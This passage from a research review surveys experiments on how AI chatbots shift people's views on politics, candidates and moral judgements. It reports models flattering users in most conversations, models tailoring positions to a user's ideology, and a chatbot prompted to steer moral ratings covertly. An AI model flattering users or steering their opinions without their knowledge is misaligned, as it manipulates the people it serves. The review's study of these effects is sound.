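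Among the liberals, 23 moved towards the AI's position, seven moved away and 32 did not change their ratings. Many of those 32 argued angrily with the chatbot, and some may have become more certain of their views. Some liberals had already chosen the lowest rating, so the scale may have hidden some movement away from the AI's position.

Across both groups, 19 of the 97 people who used an opposing chatbot (20%) moved away from its views. Among those who used the neutral chatbot, 18 of 103 (17%) moved in the same direction. This small difference gives almost no support to the idea that an opposing slant pushes people further from it.

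It is also doubtful that these participants were reacting to a clash of values. The chatbot that favoured cuts appealed to lower deficits and reduced spending, which are conservative values. Conservatives who resisted it may have objected to its conclusion about the military rather than to the value in its argument. The study covered one issue, had small subgroups and used prompts that ordered the chatbot to persuade, so its count of "over half of liberals" doesn't show how common backfire is. The result is a reason to test for backfire in a larger experiment.

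### A stance without an order to persuade

The voice experiment by Frantzi and colleagues more clearly separates having a stance from being ordered to persuade. Participants in the UK rated whether feminism had gone too far, on a scale from 0 ("not gone far enough") to 10 ("gone too far"). Most then spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. In two conditions, the system prompt gave the model a position and asked it to maintain it "if tenable", but none of the prompts told it to persuade anyone.

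| Condition | Did the AI have a stance? | Was it told to persuade? | Shift compared with the control group, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not far enough" | Yes | No | 9.6 towards "not far enough" |
| "Too far" | Yes | No | 3.8 towards "too far" |
| No stance | No | No | 3.7 towards "not far enough" |
| Control: recording one's own views | No AI | No AI | Comparison group |

All three shifts were statistically significant. The one in the no-stance condition concerns the model's default behaviour, which the next section takes up.

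The figures in the table apply to a person who started at 5, the middle of the scale. The "not far enough" version had a larger effect on people who disagreed with it, by 0.25 points on the 0-to-10 scale for each step further towards "too far". For a person who started at 8, the estimated shift was therefore

0.96 + (3 × 0.25) = 1.71

or about 17 points out of 100. For a person who started at 2 it was about 2 points. Some of this difference must come from the scale itself, because someone at 2 has little room to move down.

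The "not far enough" version shifted people's views much more than the "too far" version. Frantzi and colleagues think this is because the model already leaned towards the first position and could argue for it more coherently. In their analysis of the transcripts, done with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the "too far" version used cautious language in 89% of conversations and changed the subject to avoid an argument in 55%, far more often than the other versions. It also addressed the initial reasons of only 24.5% of users who disagreed with it, compared with 82.7% for the "not far enough" version.

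Participants found the two versions about equally persuasive, though their answers had moved by different amounts. The researchers say there may be fewer good arguments that feminism has gone too far, in which case the difference comes from the topic rather than the model.

Measured against the no-stance version instead, the two instructions had effects of similar size. The no-stance version itself moved views 0.37 points toward "not far enough" on the 0-to-10 scale. The instruction to support "not far enough" added 0.59 points to that shift (0.96 − 0.37), and the instruction to support "too far" moved views 0.75 points in the other direction (0.38 + 0.37). These effects equal about 6 and 7.5 points out of 100. On this reading, the model's existing lean explains most of the imbalance, and the evasive arguments of the "too far" version did little to reduce its effect.

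Flattery doesn't explain the shifts either. In every condition, Gemini classified at least 87% of conversations as containing excessive praise or softened disagreement from the model. Users in these conversations felt that the AI agreed with them more, but their opinions shifted no more than other users' did.

About 29% of the people who passed the experiment's first attention check dropped out. Many had technical trouble, and 107 of the 254 dropouts never opened the voice application. The groups' starting opinions were similar, so dropout probably didn't create the whole effect, but it adds some uncertainty to the smaller shifts of 3 or 4 points.

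### Writing assistants that suggest one side

An AI can also express a slant through the suggestions it offers to complete a user's sentences, which the user can accept, edit or ignore. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a PhD candidate at Cornell University, says in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that these tools are already built into Gmail, Google Docs and social media.

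The research began with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, in which Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant set up to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. Another 500 people then judged the opinions in the posts.

The posts leaned towards the assistant's side. Fisher and colleagues, who used the experiment to plan their own, put the effect on expressed opinions at about 0.5 standard deviations. But a slanted post is weak evidence of a changed attitude, because the AI may have written part of it and a hurried writer might accept a sentence without believing it. Jakesch and colleagues therefore also surveyed the writers about social media afterwards, and those answers had shifted too.

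AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most of the writers did not notice the assistant was biased. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". The team found the same influence when it repeated the experiment with another topic.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test, with 2,582 people in two preregistered experiments. Science Advances published the work in March 2026. The issues included standardised testing in education, the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The attitudes people expressed in their writing and in a survey afterwards again moved towards the AI's position.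 Most participants were again unaware of the slant, whereas 54% of those who used a slanted chatbot in Fisher and colleagues' experiment recognised it.

Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports the shift as roughly 0.5 points on a 1-to-5 scale, or about 12 points out of 100. That would be more than the 9.4-point average in the British persuasion trials. But the figure is a news site's rounded summary, and the experiments used different issues and people, so the comparison doesn't show that autocomplete persuades better than a chatbot told to persuade.

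Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports the researchers' view that people change their minds because they write the biased opinions themselves. This fits the finding that suggestions had a stronger effect than a ready-made list of arguments. But a person who has just written that the death penalty should be illegal may adjust their opinion to match, or may only want their survey answer to be consistent with what they wrote.

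Yet Particle.news reports that attitudes moved even among people who did not accept the suggested text. Since they did not write the AI's words, reading the suggestions must have had some influence, perhaps by bringing one side's reasons to mind as they decided what to write. Their own sentences may still have shifted towards the AI's side, so reading and writing could each explain part of the change.

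### Why obscure topics may give larger shifts

Fisher and colleagues chose obscure policies so that participants would have few fixed opinions. This resembles ordinary use, since people often ask an AI about things they don't know, but it probably makes the shifts larger than they would be on abortion or gun laws.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that a person's answer is the average of all the considerations they have in mind, each scored from 0 to 10. If they have n considerations with an average of A, and the AI adds m more with an average of B, then

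new answer = (n × A + m × B) ÷ (n + m)

In an invented example, a person has 20 considerations about abortion, with an average score of 8. An AI that adds five considerations with an average score of 2 would move them to (160 + 10) ÷ 25 = 6.8, a shift of 1.2. If the same person had only one consideration about covenant marriage, also scored 8, the AI would move them to (8 + 10) ÷ 6 = 3, a shift of 5. Real people don't weigh every consideration equally, but the AI supplies a larger share of what they know about an unfamiliar topic.

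People also have fewer outside cues on obscure topics. Most Americans know where the parties stand on abortion, so they can recognise a partisan answer and discount it, but few know which party favours the Lacey Act. Fisher and colleagues suggest that without signals from political leaders, people may not follow their party's usual line. This could also explain why the neutral version moved Republicans in the liberal direction.

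People's starting views also matter. In Belot and Briscese's survey, 43% of people chose one end or the other of the slider on abortion, and many of them have probably heard the AI's arguments before. Even when Argyle and colleagues told GPT-4 to argue against people's existing views on immigration, attitudes moved by only about 3 points out of 100.

None of these experiments gave people the same slanted AI on both an obscure topic and a familiar one, so how much the effect differs between the two is unknown. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* provides the closest evidence. Slanted summaries moved attitudes on four debated topics, and the effect depended on how familiar people were with the issue.

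But people's answers also moved on feminism, the death penalty and school funding, which are all familiar subjects, after they used a slanted AI. It is therefore most reasonable to expect a smaller shift on abortion or guns than on covenant marriage, but not necessarily zero.

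## Do views move when the AI is left at its default settings?

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics use a default model, with no hidden instructions to answer as a Republican or to win an argument. Any political lean it has varies with the issue and sometimes with the user. Researchers therefore need to measure a model's lean on an issue before they can tell whether people's views have moved towards it.

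### What default models say

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) scored six models' answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). A scripted user chatted with each model for seven turns and revealed a view on abortion, anywhere from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. In some conversations, the user asked the question immediately, without revealing a view. Timoneda counted a reply as a refusal if it described both sides without taking a position.

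| Model | Refusals (%) | Average score when it took a position, from the lowest to the highest user group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76 | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78 | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85 | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92 | Moderate throughout |
| Gemma 4 | 100 | None |

GPT-5.5 was the only model that regularly took a position with users who had revealed nothing, and its average was 6.8, on the side of legal abortion. When users had shared their views, it gave liberals strongly liberal answers and strong conservatives answers close to a compromise. Claude took a position in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its replies to everyone else. The scores for DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok are less certain because they come from the minority of replies in which those models took a position.

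If Timoneda had scored every refusal as a 5, most of these models would have looked moderate. A model that gave liberals an 8 and conservatives a 2 would also average 5, although neither group would see a moderate answer.

At the end of the abortion conversations, the user asked about a new subject, whether people should have free access to guns. Only Grok's answers followed the view the user had expressed on abortion. Gemma again refused to answer every time.

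A model's lean can also change within months. Timoneda ran the same script on Grok 3 in February 2026, and when Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, its answers averaged 9.2. In July, Grok 4.3's answers to the same users averaged between 3.9 and 4.7. An experiment on how Grok 3 affects people's views on abortion would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of Grok 4.3.

The political slant of what a model writes can differ from the opinions it gives when asked. In the weeks before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026) had six models write Swedish essays, speeches, social media captions and other texts about 107 policy proposals. When the request named no side, GPT mostly wrote balanced text on 77 of the proposals. Grok mostly wrote text that argued only in favor on 50 proposals, and DeepSeek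 did so on 38.

Some of that support probably comes from the wording of the requests. One of the "neutral" requests asked for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. The models' texts on gender show the same problem. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), texts from the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. These proposals are politically opposed, so a consistent lean would have produced support for one and opposition to the other.

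Grok stands out more clearly because its answers fell on the conservative side on both, at −0.46 and +1.92. Its answers were also more supportive than the other models' of deporting people for minor offences and of requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants. Bruinsma and colleagues found that all six models came numerically closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's main centre-left party, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

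Of Timoneda's models, GPT was the most willing to take a side on abortion, but it was the least likely to take one in the Swedish texts. The two teams used different versions of GPT and gave it different tasks. Timoneda's users pressed for an answer, while the Swedish requests were for a piece of writing. A user who asks for a summary of the abortion debate may therefore see much less of a model's lean than one who demands its opinion.

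### Discussing policy with a default model

Kaiping Chen and colleagues found an early sign that people adopt a default model's lean. They had more than 3,000 people discuss climate change or Black Lives Matter with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Those who had supported these causes least moved furthest towards them, even though they enjoyed the conversation less than others did. But they also had the most room to become more supportive, so comparing answers before and after the chat could exaggerate the effect.

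Hewitt and colleagues ran a much stronger test in *DeliberationBench*, because they had a control group that chatted about travel. Participants rated proposals on one of 12 topics, talked with one of six models and rated the proposals again. Of the 65 proposals, 29 concerned US politics (taxes, benefits, energy and voting rules) and the rest concerned how chatbots should behave. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much since the earlier studies they wanted to compare their results with.

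The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1. In the policy conversations, the system prompt instructed them only to keep their name and maker secret, so that people's opinions of a company would not affect the results. The text box already contained a first message, which participants could edit, asking the model to be a discussion partner and help them explore their own views. Participants then sent an average of 6.6 messages over about ten minutes, and 72% said they enjoyed the conversation.

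People's views shifted significantly compared with those of the travel group. Individual answers changed by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on US politics and 1.30 on chatbots, but these averages ignore direction, so they don't show the size of the net shift. Hewitt and colleagues describe the changes as modest compared with those that models produce when told to persuade.

The six models had similar effects, even though people liked some more than others. Participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities, such as accuracy and enjoyment, and rated DeepSeek highly. How much people enjoyed talking with a model was a poor predictor of how much it influenced them.

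Hewitt and colleagues also used the travel group to check whether the changes followed a pattern. They compared the changes with the results of four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. In a deliberative poll, organisers recruit a random sample of citizens and ask for their views. The citizens then read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other, before answering the same questions again. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the method to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly.

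Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction after conversations with an AI as it did in the polls. This association was statistically significant for both the US political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no such association (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so the pattern came from discussing the issue rather than from using a chatbot or answering the same question twice.

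A p-value doesn't measure how closely the two sets of changes matched, but in an ordinary test on 29 independent proposals, a p-value of 0.02 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. The poll results would then account for only about 18% of the variation between proposals in how people's views moved after talking with an AI. Hewitt and colleagues point out that random error in both sets of results makes the match look weaker than it is, so the true correlation could be higher.

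### Does a match with deliberation make the influence acceptable?

Hewitt and colleagues think a match like this is a reason to regard an AI's influence as acceptable. People who disagree about taxes will never agree on which way an AI should move opinions about them, but they might still agree that a fair process is a good way to change one's mind. In a deliberative poll, people hear from both sides, learn new facts and decide for themselves. If an AI moves opinions in the same directions as a deliberative poll does, that is some evidence that it is informing people rather than manipulating them.

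One advantage of the argument is that it doesn't treat every change of opinion as harm. Someone who changes their mind about a wealth tax after learning from a chatbot how it works has gained something, but a benchmark that rewarded models for leaving opinions unchanged would count that as a failure.

But correlation is a lenient test, because it doesn't detect a shift that is the same on every proposal. Suppose deliberation changes average support for four proposals favoured by liberals by −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 points. A biased AI that moves people one extra point in the liberal direction on each proposal would produce changes of 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, and the correlation between the two sets would be 1. It would also be 1 if an AI moved people in the same directions as deliberation but three times as far. A stricter test would measure the difference between the two changes on each proposal,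 which is one point in the first example.

The polls also brought people closer together, which the AI conversations did not. During the polls, the standard deviation of answers fell by 0.13 points on average, and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican fell by 0.31. After the AI conversations, the standard deviation rose by 0.11 points on the US political proposals, and the gap between the parties barely changed (+0.03). The rise in the standard deviation was not clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so it is weak evidence that AI drives people apart. The lack of convergence is more important, because deliberative polls seem fair in large part because participants hear from people who disagree with them.

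Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this. Timoneda's results make this explanation plausible, at least for models that gave liberals and conservatives different answers. If a model slightly strengthens each side's existing views, the changes can cancel out in the average even though the two sides have moved apart.

The polls are an imperfect standard too. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing material, and an AI with newer evidence could move people in a better direction than a poll from 2019 did. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also warn that a match doesn't prove people changed their minds for the same reasons, and advise developers not to train models to score well on the benchmark.

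Their results are still somewhat reassuring about taxes, energy and voting rules, where default models mostly didn't push opinion in directions that informed citizens had rejected. The benchmark doesn't cover abortion or gun laws, so the results don't show how default models affect opinion on those issues. People often disagree about them because of values rather than facts, and it is less obvious that more information should move everyone the same way.

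### A default lean on feminism

The voice experiment by Frantzi and colleagues shows the size of the shift more clearly, because it reports the net change on a single familiar issue. GPT-4o with no assigned stance moved people 3.7 points out of 100 towards the view that feminism has "not gone far enough", compared with people who only recorded their own opinions.

People who disagreed with the model's lean moved further, by an extra 0.12 points on the 0-to-10 scale for each step towards "too far". Someone who started at 8 would therefore have moved by about

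0.37 + (3 × 0.12) = 0.73

or 7 points out of 100, while someone who started at 2 would hardly have moved at all.

GPT-4o showed this lean even though, according to Frantzi and colleagues, it flattered users or softened its criticism in 98% of these conversations. In 73% of them, it also introduced facts or examples that the user hadn't mentioned. If those facts and examples mostly supported one side, they could have moved users' opinions even while the model praised what users said.

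The researchers shaped these conversations slightly, with a prompt that set the topic and told the model to keep people talking. They tested only one issue and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, so the result shows that a default model can move opinion on a familiar issue, but not that most default models do.

### Looking for information

People usually ask a chatbot for facts rather than for a discussion. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's political lean affects people who use it this way. They first asked 31 models 46 questions from a large US election survey. Many models gave a mix of strongly liberal and strongly conservative answers that partly cancelled out. Mistral Nemo, for example, gave very liberal answers on healthcare, immigration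 and abortion but very conservative ones on gun control and the police. An experimenter who assumed that it leaned left on every issue would have looked for a shift in the wrong direction on guns.

The researchers then asked 1,500 Americans four policy questions each, in January and February 2025. For each question, they randomly assigned participants to see a chat window or not. Participants who saw the window had to spend at least three minutes on the question and the chat before answering. They chatted with a model that had extreme views on that topic but had not been told to persuade. Participants used two thirds of their messages to request information and only 3.5% to ask for the model's own position.

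With the chat window, people were 5 percentage points more likely to give the answer the model had given. The effect was largest on questions about the police (8 points) and immigration (7 points). Aldahoul and colleagues found no clear differences in the effect by people's interest in politics, how much news they followed or how familiar they were with chatbots, although they had expected all three to matter.

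Five percentage points means that about one answer in 20 changed from disagreeing with the model to agreeing with it. Like a change in vote share, this figure can't be converted into points on a slider.

The 5-point figure probably overstates the effect of an ordinary model, because Aldahoul and colleagues chose models with extreme views on each topic. Some of the effect may also come from extra time to think, since the median person spent 225 seconds on a question with a chat window and 16 seconds without one. But extra thought alone could explain the result only if it moved people toward the model's answer, and the models' answers were not all on the same side.

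Aldahoul and colleagues also found that agreement with the model rose by about 1.2 points with each question people asked it. This is weaker evidence because participants chose how many questions to ask, and those who found the answers convincing may have asked more.

### Biden or Trump

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence on views of a candidate rather than a policy. It covers the US presidential race while Joe Biden was still expected to be the Democratic nominee. When 18 models voted 100 times each, 16 chose Biden every time. The models also declined 36% of requests to describe the negative effects of Biden's policies, compared with 17% of those about Donald Trump's.

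In the experiment, 935 registered voters divided 100 points between Biden and Trump. Most then had five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, and the rest wrote down their own thoughts about political questions. The models were prompted to discuss the candidates' policies but not to persuade anyone. All three tended to favour Biden, even when talking with Trump supporters.

People who talked with a model gave Biden 1.5 to 2.3 more points out of 100 than the writing group did, depending on the model. The average rose from 50.8 before the conversation to 52.4 after it. The table breaks this down by the candidate people preferred at the start.

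| Initial preference | Points for Biden before | Points for Biden after |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | 8.1 | 10.6 |
| Neither | 50.0 | 54.2 |
| Biden | 93.1 | 93.1 |

Some of the rise among Trump supporters may be drift back towards the middle of the scale. But drift alone would also have affected Biden supporters, who did not drift even though they started closer to their end of the scale than Trump supporters were to theirs.

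Potter and colleagues also report that Biden's lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, which sounds much larger. They counted anyone who gave a candidate more than 50 points as that candidate's voter. Suppose 48 out of 100 people favour each candidate and the other four give both 50 points. If those four move to 51 points for Biden, his lead grows from 0 to 4 percentage points, but the average rises by only 0.04 points. The comparison with the writing group is therefore the better measure of how far attitudes moved, while the lead shows how much a small movement could matter in a close race.

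Models with a stronger lean didn't always shift views more. Llama 3 favoured Biden most, but it moved Trump supporters by only 0.8 points, compared with 3.5 for Claude and 3.3 for GPT-4. Some Trump supporters complained that the AI was plainly left-wing, and they may have discounted what it wrote. Undecided voters moved furthest with Llama 3, from 50 to 57 points for Biden.

These models are now more than two years old, and companies have changed how their products handle elections. The ChatGPT audit before the 2026 midterms found that outright recommendations were very rare. A repeat of the experiment with a current model might find a smaller effect, or one that depends more on what the model knows about the user.

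### Reading a summary of a historical event

The smallest exposure to AI in these experiments was a short text about history. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a series of protests in 1968, in which students demanded courses on the history and culture of students of colour.

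The researchers randomly assigned participants to read summaries from Wikipedia or GPT-4o. For the default GPT-4o summaries, they told the model only to write as a historian and teacher. For others, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions to adopt. All the summaries were factually accurate but differed in framing and emphasis. Participants then answered questions about related present-day issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

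| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | About 2.5 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | About 5 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | About 3 more conservative |

The default summary had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal one. GPT-4o also tended to write liberal summaries of similar events, even when it wasn't told to write as a historian, so the lean in the two test summaries was not specific to the Seattle strike or the prompt.

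The evidence that the default summaries changed opinions is weaker than the averages suggest. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant effect of the default text in any group, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect. The overall effect is roughly an average of the group effects, so it can't be real if all of them are zero. There may be an effect too small to detect in the smaller groups, or the overall difference may be partly due to chance. The evidence for the liberal framing is stronger, since it moved opinions in all three groups by similar amounts.

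People who read GPT-4o's account of the strike gave more liberal answers than people who read Wikipedia's, but this comparison doesn't show which account was fairer. Wikipedia's could have had a conservative slant, or both could have moved readers in the same direction by different amounts.

Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that he had thought the study was quite likely to find no effect (Dolan, 2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*). He thinks the summaries had an effect because few participants knew about the events. He would expect no shift for the September 11 attacks, because most people already have firm opinions about them. He calls the effects modest but thinks they could add up over many uses of a chatbot.

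### How much weaker are default models?

Three of these experiments report a net shift that can be put on a 0-to-100 scale:

| Study | What people did with the default model | Comparison group | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frantzi and colleagues | Talked about feminism for ten minutes | Recorded their own views | 3.7 |
| Shu and colleagues | Read two history summaries | Read Wikipedia | 2.5 |
| Potter and colleagues | Had five exchanges about Biden and Trump | Wrote down their own views | 1.5 to 2.3 |

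In the large British trials, models instructed to persuade moved people by an average of 9.4 points. The default effects are about a sixth to two fifths of that size. The difference is also large in the share of people who end up on the AI's side. Aldahoul and colleagues found that this share rose by 5 percentage points, while it rose by 20 when Chen, Kalla and Le told GPT-5 to persuade people about college tuition and the minimum wage.

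The gap between chatbots that try to persuade and those that don't looks narrower for candidates. The chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris in 2024 moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and Trump supporters in the experiment by Potter and colleagues moved 2.5 points towards Biden without any attempt at persuasion. The 2.5-point figure only compares views before and after, so part of the shift may have happened anyway. Persuasive chatbots also move people less on candidates than on most policies.

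None of these experiments compared a default model with the same model instructed to persuade, on the same question and with the same kind of participants, so the ratios are rough. Still, one would expect a default model to have a smaller effect, because a persuasive chatbot fills the conversation with facts for one side, while a default model mostly answers what the user asks and often includes the other side's case.

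The direction of these shifts depends on which models the researchers used. All three shifts in the table were in a liberal direction and came from models released in 2024. Timoneda found that when Grok 4.3 took a position on abortion, it was a restrictive one, so that model might well move its users in a conservative direction.

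## Can an AI change views on human rights and moral values?

Default models moved people's answers on feminism and presidential candidates, topics on which opinions range across the whole scale. Agreement with human-rights principles is much higher to begin with. In Belot and Briscese's survey, more than 80% of the Americans gave each of five such principles at least 8 out of 10, so an AI that supports human rights could not raise their answers much.

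### The principle and its application

Suppose that 100 people rate a statement against torture from 0 to 10, and 60 choose 10, 20 choose 9, ten choose 8 and ten choose 5, for a mean of 9.1. If a conversation with an AI made everyone want to raise their rating by one point, only the 40 people below 10 could do so, and the mean would rise by 0.4, or 4 points on a 100-point scale. If an equally persuasive AI made everyone want to lower their rating by one point, all of them could, and the mean would fall by 1.0, or 10 points on that scale.

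A general principle also leaves many questions open. Two people who both rate their agreement with the right to seek asylum at 10 may disagree about whether a government can stop taking applications for a month after an earthquake. Rights also conflict with each other, as when a politician's right to privacy limits a newspaper's freedom of expression. Opinions on such questions are usually more divided, so an AI could move people in either direction while their agreement with the principle stays at 10.

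A person whose answers all change in this way has arguably changed their mind about the principle too. If someone agrees that everyone may protest, but after a conversation opposes protests by every group a researcher names, their 10 on the general statement means very little. This is a good reason to ask about applications as well as principles. A change on one application is much weaker evidence that the person's principle has changed, since people can accept a right and sincerely disagree about its limits.

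No published experiment appears to have asked people to rate statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights before and after contact with an AI. The closest experiments measured support for a group's rights, judgements about particular acts, or how people prioritise their values, so they offer only indirect evidence.

### Support for a group's rights

In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,877 US adults either to talk with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to go straight to the final questions. Everyone had already filled in a questionnaire from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people judge right and wrong by five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The system prompt told GPT-4o to increase support for transgender rights over about six exchanges, using arguments that fitted the person's main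 concerns. For example, it might write about unequal treatment at work for someone who valued fairness, or cite medical associations for someone who valued authority.

Participants then rated their warmth towards transgender people from 0 to 100 and their agreement with three statements about rights. One was that transgender people "deserve the same rights and protections as other Americans", which is close to a general principle of equality. Another was that Congress should pass laws to protect them from job discrimination, which is a specific policy. The researchers averaged the three answers, so their main results don't show whether views on the principle or the policy changed.

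Warmth rose by 3.9 to 5.2 points, depending on the statistical adjustment. Agreement with the rights statements rose by 0.09 to 0.13 standard deviations, while willingness to act, for example by signing a petition, rose by 0.23 to 0.28. A ceiling effect could explain some of this difference, because people who already fully support equal rights can't agree more strongly but can still become more willing to sign something. The prompt also told GPT-4o to end by suggesting action, so some participants may have repeated in the survey what they had just promised the chatbot.

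People gained about half a point less warmth for every ten points of warmth they started with. Crabtree and colleagues think this was probably a ceiling effect.

Dropout makes the result for rights less certain. About 12% of the people assigned to the chatbot left before the final questions, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Standard adjustments for dropout hardly changed the estimates. Under the most unfavourable assumptions about who left, the effect on willingness to act was still positive, but the effects on warmth and on agreement with rights could have been zero or slightly negative. Those assumptions are extreme, so the AI probably raised support for transgender rights a little.

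The evidence that matching arguments to people's values helped is weaker. An AI that rated the transcripts found that fairness received the most emphasis in about nine out of ten conversations, though participants' own priorities varied much more. GPT-4o used both of a person's two main concerns in 36% of conversations and neither in 16%. A full match was associated with about 4.8 more points of warmth than no match, after adjusting for people's values, ideology and other traits. However, participants were not randomly assigned to good or poor matches, and the experiment had no chatbot that ignored people's values. Receptive participants may have written replies that led GPT-4o to better-matched arguments. In the British trials, tying a position to the listener's values also worked less well than simply instructing the AI to persuade.

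The control group in this experiment did nothing between the two sets of questions, so thinking about transgender people for a few minutes could account for part of the effect. Costello, Pennycook and colleagues used a more closely matched control group in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*. They assigned 1,108 US adults to an AI-led conversation about immigration or to one with the same structure about smartphones. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and increased support for pro-immigration policies. Because both groups used a chatbot, chatbot use alone can't explain the difference, but thinking about immigrants still might.

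Feelings about a group can also change without any discussion of its rights. In *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, Rand describes an experiment with 1,224 US adults who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Some talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to debunk it. Their belief weakened, and those who had viewed Jews unfavourably came to view them more favourably. This doesn't show that their views on rights changed, because a person can dislike a group and still think its members should have equal rights.

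### Judgements about particular acts

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng and colleagues asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. The researchers chose eight scenarios that pilot participants had rated near the middle of the scale, so that ratings could move in either direction.

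Participants discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot, for five minutes each. If a participant had rated an act above 5, the system prompt told the chatbot to make the judgement more lenient by raising points such as pressure on the person or the chance to repair the harm. If the rating was below 5, it told the chatbot to make the judgement stricter, for instance by pointing to foreseeable harm or neglected duties. For a rating of exactly 5, the direction was random. The prompt also told the chatbot never to reveal which way it was steering. For the other four scenarios, participants chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

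Among 26 people who had both kinds of conversation and answered the follow-up, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for stricter judgements and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency. These shifts equal about 16 and 5 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The average stayed at 5.4 after the neutral chats.

That stable average could hide regression to the mean, so Teng and colleagues looked separately at control scenarios that people had first rated above and below 5. Ratings did not change significantly in either set during the session, and in both sets they changed less than ratings of the scenarios people had discussed with the persuasive chatbot. The difference was barely significant for leniency (p = 0.045) and clearer for strictness (p = 0.008).

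The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, except when someone started there. A balanced discussion might have had the same effect, because people who judged an act harshly would have heard excuses for it and people who judged it mildly would have heard about the harm. The neutral chats can't rule this out, since nobody in them discussed the act. A better comparison would be a chatbot that discussed the same scenario without pushing in either direction, or one that sometimes argued for a more extreme rating.

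Participants in the study by Teng and colleagues rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. The researchers conclude from this that participants did not notice the influence, but someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still like it. A small study can also miss a modest difference in ratings. To find out whether participants noticed, the researchers would have had to ask them what the chatbot was trying to do.

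The study's title refers to moral values, but its ratings measure judgements about cases. A person who comes to see the manager's decision as less serious may value fairness as much as before but have thought of a reason why this promotion was less unfair. Participants' ratings of how much punishment the person being judged deserved did not change significantly straight after either kind of persuasive conversation, when the researchers analysed the two directions separately. Human-rights questions are often about consequences, such as whether a court may imprison someone, so a shift in disapproval alone may have little bearing on them.

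### The relative importance of values

A person who rates every value highly may still give some more weight than others. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured these priorities to see whether an AI could change them without recommending anything. They asked 200 US adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, one after another. In one dilemma, a person had to choose between taking a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live.

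Participants wrote their first and third pieces of advice without AI. Before writing the second, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The system prompt instructed the model to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend a choice. It didn't mention any specific values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text about the considerations in the dilemma.

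After each piece of advice, participants read 19 short descriptions of people and rated how much each one resembled them, from 1 to 6. The researchers combined most of these ratings into four broad values and calculated a score for personal focus:

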